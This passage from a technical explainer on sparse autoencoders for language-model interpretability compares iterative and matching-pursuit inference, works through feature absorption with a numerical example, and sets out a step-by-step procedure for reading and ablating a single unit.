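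Vafaii and colleagues changed both inference and learning. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder, and overlapping units suppress each other over repeated updates. They trained it on 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with 524,288 units. It scored 0.827 on a test of whether changing one attribute of a represented concept leaves its other attributes unchanged. The best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. Another iterative method with a different learning rule scored 0.685, so iteration alone does not explain the improvement. Their experiments on artificial data give more direct evidence that competition matters, because removing the interactions between units hurt dictionary recovery more as overlap increased.

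### Matching-pursuit autoencoders

Another approach builds the search into the autoencoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) turned matching pursuit, a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit, into an encoder with a fixed number of steps. Each step finds the element with the largest inner product with the residual, adds it to the reconstruction and subtracts it from the residual (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), so the next element has to account for what is left.

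For the plaid input (2, 0), the method picks the test element with a coefficient of 2 and stops because nothing remains. This avoids the single filter's mistake. For (1, 0.5), it first picks the mixture element at 1.06, which leaves (0.25, −0.25), and then the test element at 0.25. Orthogonal matching pursuit would revise these coefficients to 0.71 and 0.50, close to the 0.65 and 0.44 that sparse inference gives. Without this revision, the simpler version still picks the right units here but overstates the mixture.

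*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) describes the method as a tied TopK autoencoder that selects its units one after another instead of all at once. With tied weights, there is no separate encoder to misread, because the units compete during the search. The drawback is that no weight vector shows when a unit fires. Chanin trained these autoencoders on 300 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. According to Vafaii and colleagues, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than one-pass autoencoders but detected concepts less well and took much longer to train, so Chanin advised against them as a first choice.

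### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, happens when a unit for a general feature stops firing on some examples because a more specific unit takes over its role. For example, a unit might fire for most words that start with S but not for "short", which has its own unit.

The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Suppose the first dimension represents "starts with S" and the second represents the word "short", so most S-words are (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). With λ at 0.1, encoding "short" with the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes both units and gives a loss of 0.19. If the second element is (1, 1)/√2 instead, the loss is 0.14, because one unit is enough. The loss for other S-words is the same with either dictionary, so training favours the one that absorbs the general feature.

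These two elements are the test and mixture elements of the plaid example. The general unit is inactive for "short" for the same reason the test unit is inactive when the mask is as strong as the test. This link between absorption and cross-orientation suppression is again an inference from the equations.

Absorption affects both the encoder and decoder weights. The general unit's decoder, (1, 0), looks like an ordinary "starts with S" feature and doesn't show the exception for "short". An encoder of (1, −1) with a bias of −0.1 produces this exception through its negative weight on "short". The specific unit's decoder, (0.71, 0.71), includes both the general feature and its own. A researcher looking for words that start with S would therefore have to check both units.

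In this example, exact inference silences the general unit just as the encoder does, so a better encoder would not fix the problem. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) nevertheless links absorption to shared encoders and describes trade-offs between absorption, feature splitting (where several narrow units replace a general one) and units that never fire or fire too often. The two explanations are compatible, since an encoder could worsen absorption that the penalty already causes. But iterative inference does not always help. According to Vafaii and colleagues' account of the same work, it worsened splitting in one Gemma autoencoder and left more units permanently silent in another autoencoder, trained on a Pythia model.

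### A procedure for reading a unit

The decoder is the place to start, because it shows what the unit adds to the activation vector. Scaling it to length 1 first removes an arbitrary factor, since doubling the decoder weights and halving the unit's activity leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For only some units, comparing the decoder with the vectors for output tokens then shows which words the unit makes more likely. By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of the units in two Gemma models pointed to a coherent group of tokens. Other units may act mainly through attention, which moves information between tokens in a language model, so a unit whose decoder matches no words may still have an effect.

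A convincing decoder vector also does not prove that the unit ever fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can learn an element in the right direction while the unit's encoder activation is almost never among the K largest, which TopK keeps. How well decoders matched their target directions had a correlation of 0.66 with how specific the effects of removing those units were, so decoder direction accounted for only about 43% of the variation in specificity.

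The encoder weights and recorded activations together show when unit i fires. Its competitors can be identified by comparing, for each other unit j, the decoder overlap φᵢ · φⱼ with the encoder's response to that unit's element, wᵢ · φⱼ. If the overlap is large but the response is near zero or negative, the encoder is probably cancelling that competitor. In the absorption example, the overlap is 0.71 and the response is 0. This test comes from the interference equation, so recorded activations should confirm it. The competitor should be active on inputs where unit i is unexpectedly silent.

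Recorded activations can mislead a researcher who looks only at the strongest ones. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a feature may be less specific at lower activity. With absorption, a unit also fails to respond to some inputs that contain its supposed feature, and these inputs never appear in a list of examples where the unit fires. Researchers can find them by collecting inputs that contain the feature, whether or not the unit responds, and checking which other units are active when it doesn't.

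Another useful check is to run iterative inference with the same dictionary on a sample of inputs. If the encoder activates a unit and inference does not, the activity may be interference from overlapping elements. Mendoza-Smith's slower method is fast enough for this offline check. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* found that, for images, refining a one-pass guess for a few steps improved it and was still much faster than a full search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results show that agreement between the two methods does not establish that the dictionary is right.

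The final step is to test what the unit does by intervening on it. This usually means setting its activity to zero, which subtracts aᵢφᵢ from the activation vector, and measuring how the language model's output changes. Liu and Deng did this in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B for 100 units per layer whose decoders pointed to coherent groups of tokens. Subtracting any large vector can change the output, so they compared each unit with another from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a decoder of similar length. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the chosen unit had a larger effect on its predicted token than removing the other unit did.

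This intervention tests the decoder and provides little evidence about whether the researcher has read the encoder correctly. It can also remove more than intended. In the absorption example, the unit for "short" responds at 1.31, so removing it subtracts (0.93, 0.93) and leaves (0.07, 0.07). The model loses nearly all of the evidence that the word starts with S, as well as the evidence that it is "short". Removing the "starts with S" unit on the same word changes nothing, because that unit was already inactive. A researcher who tested only that unit could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the word's first letter.
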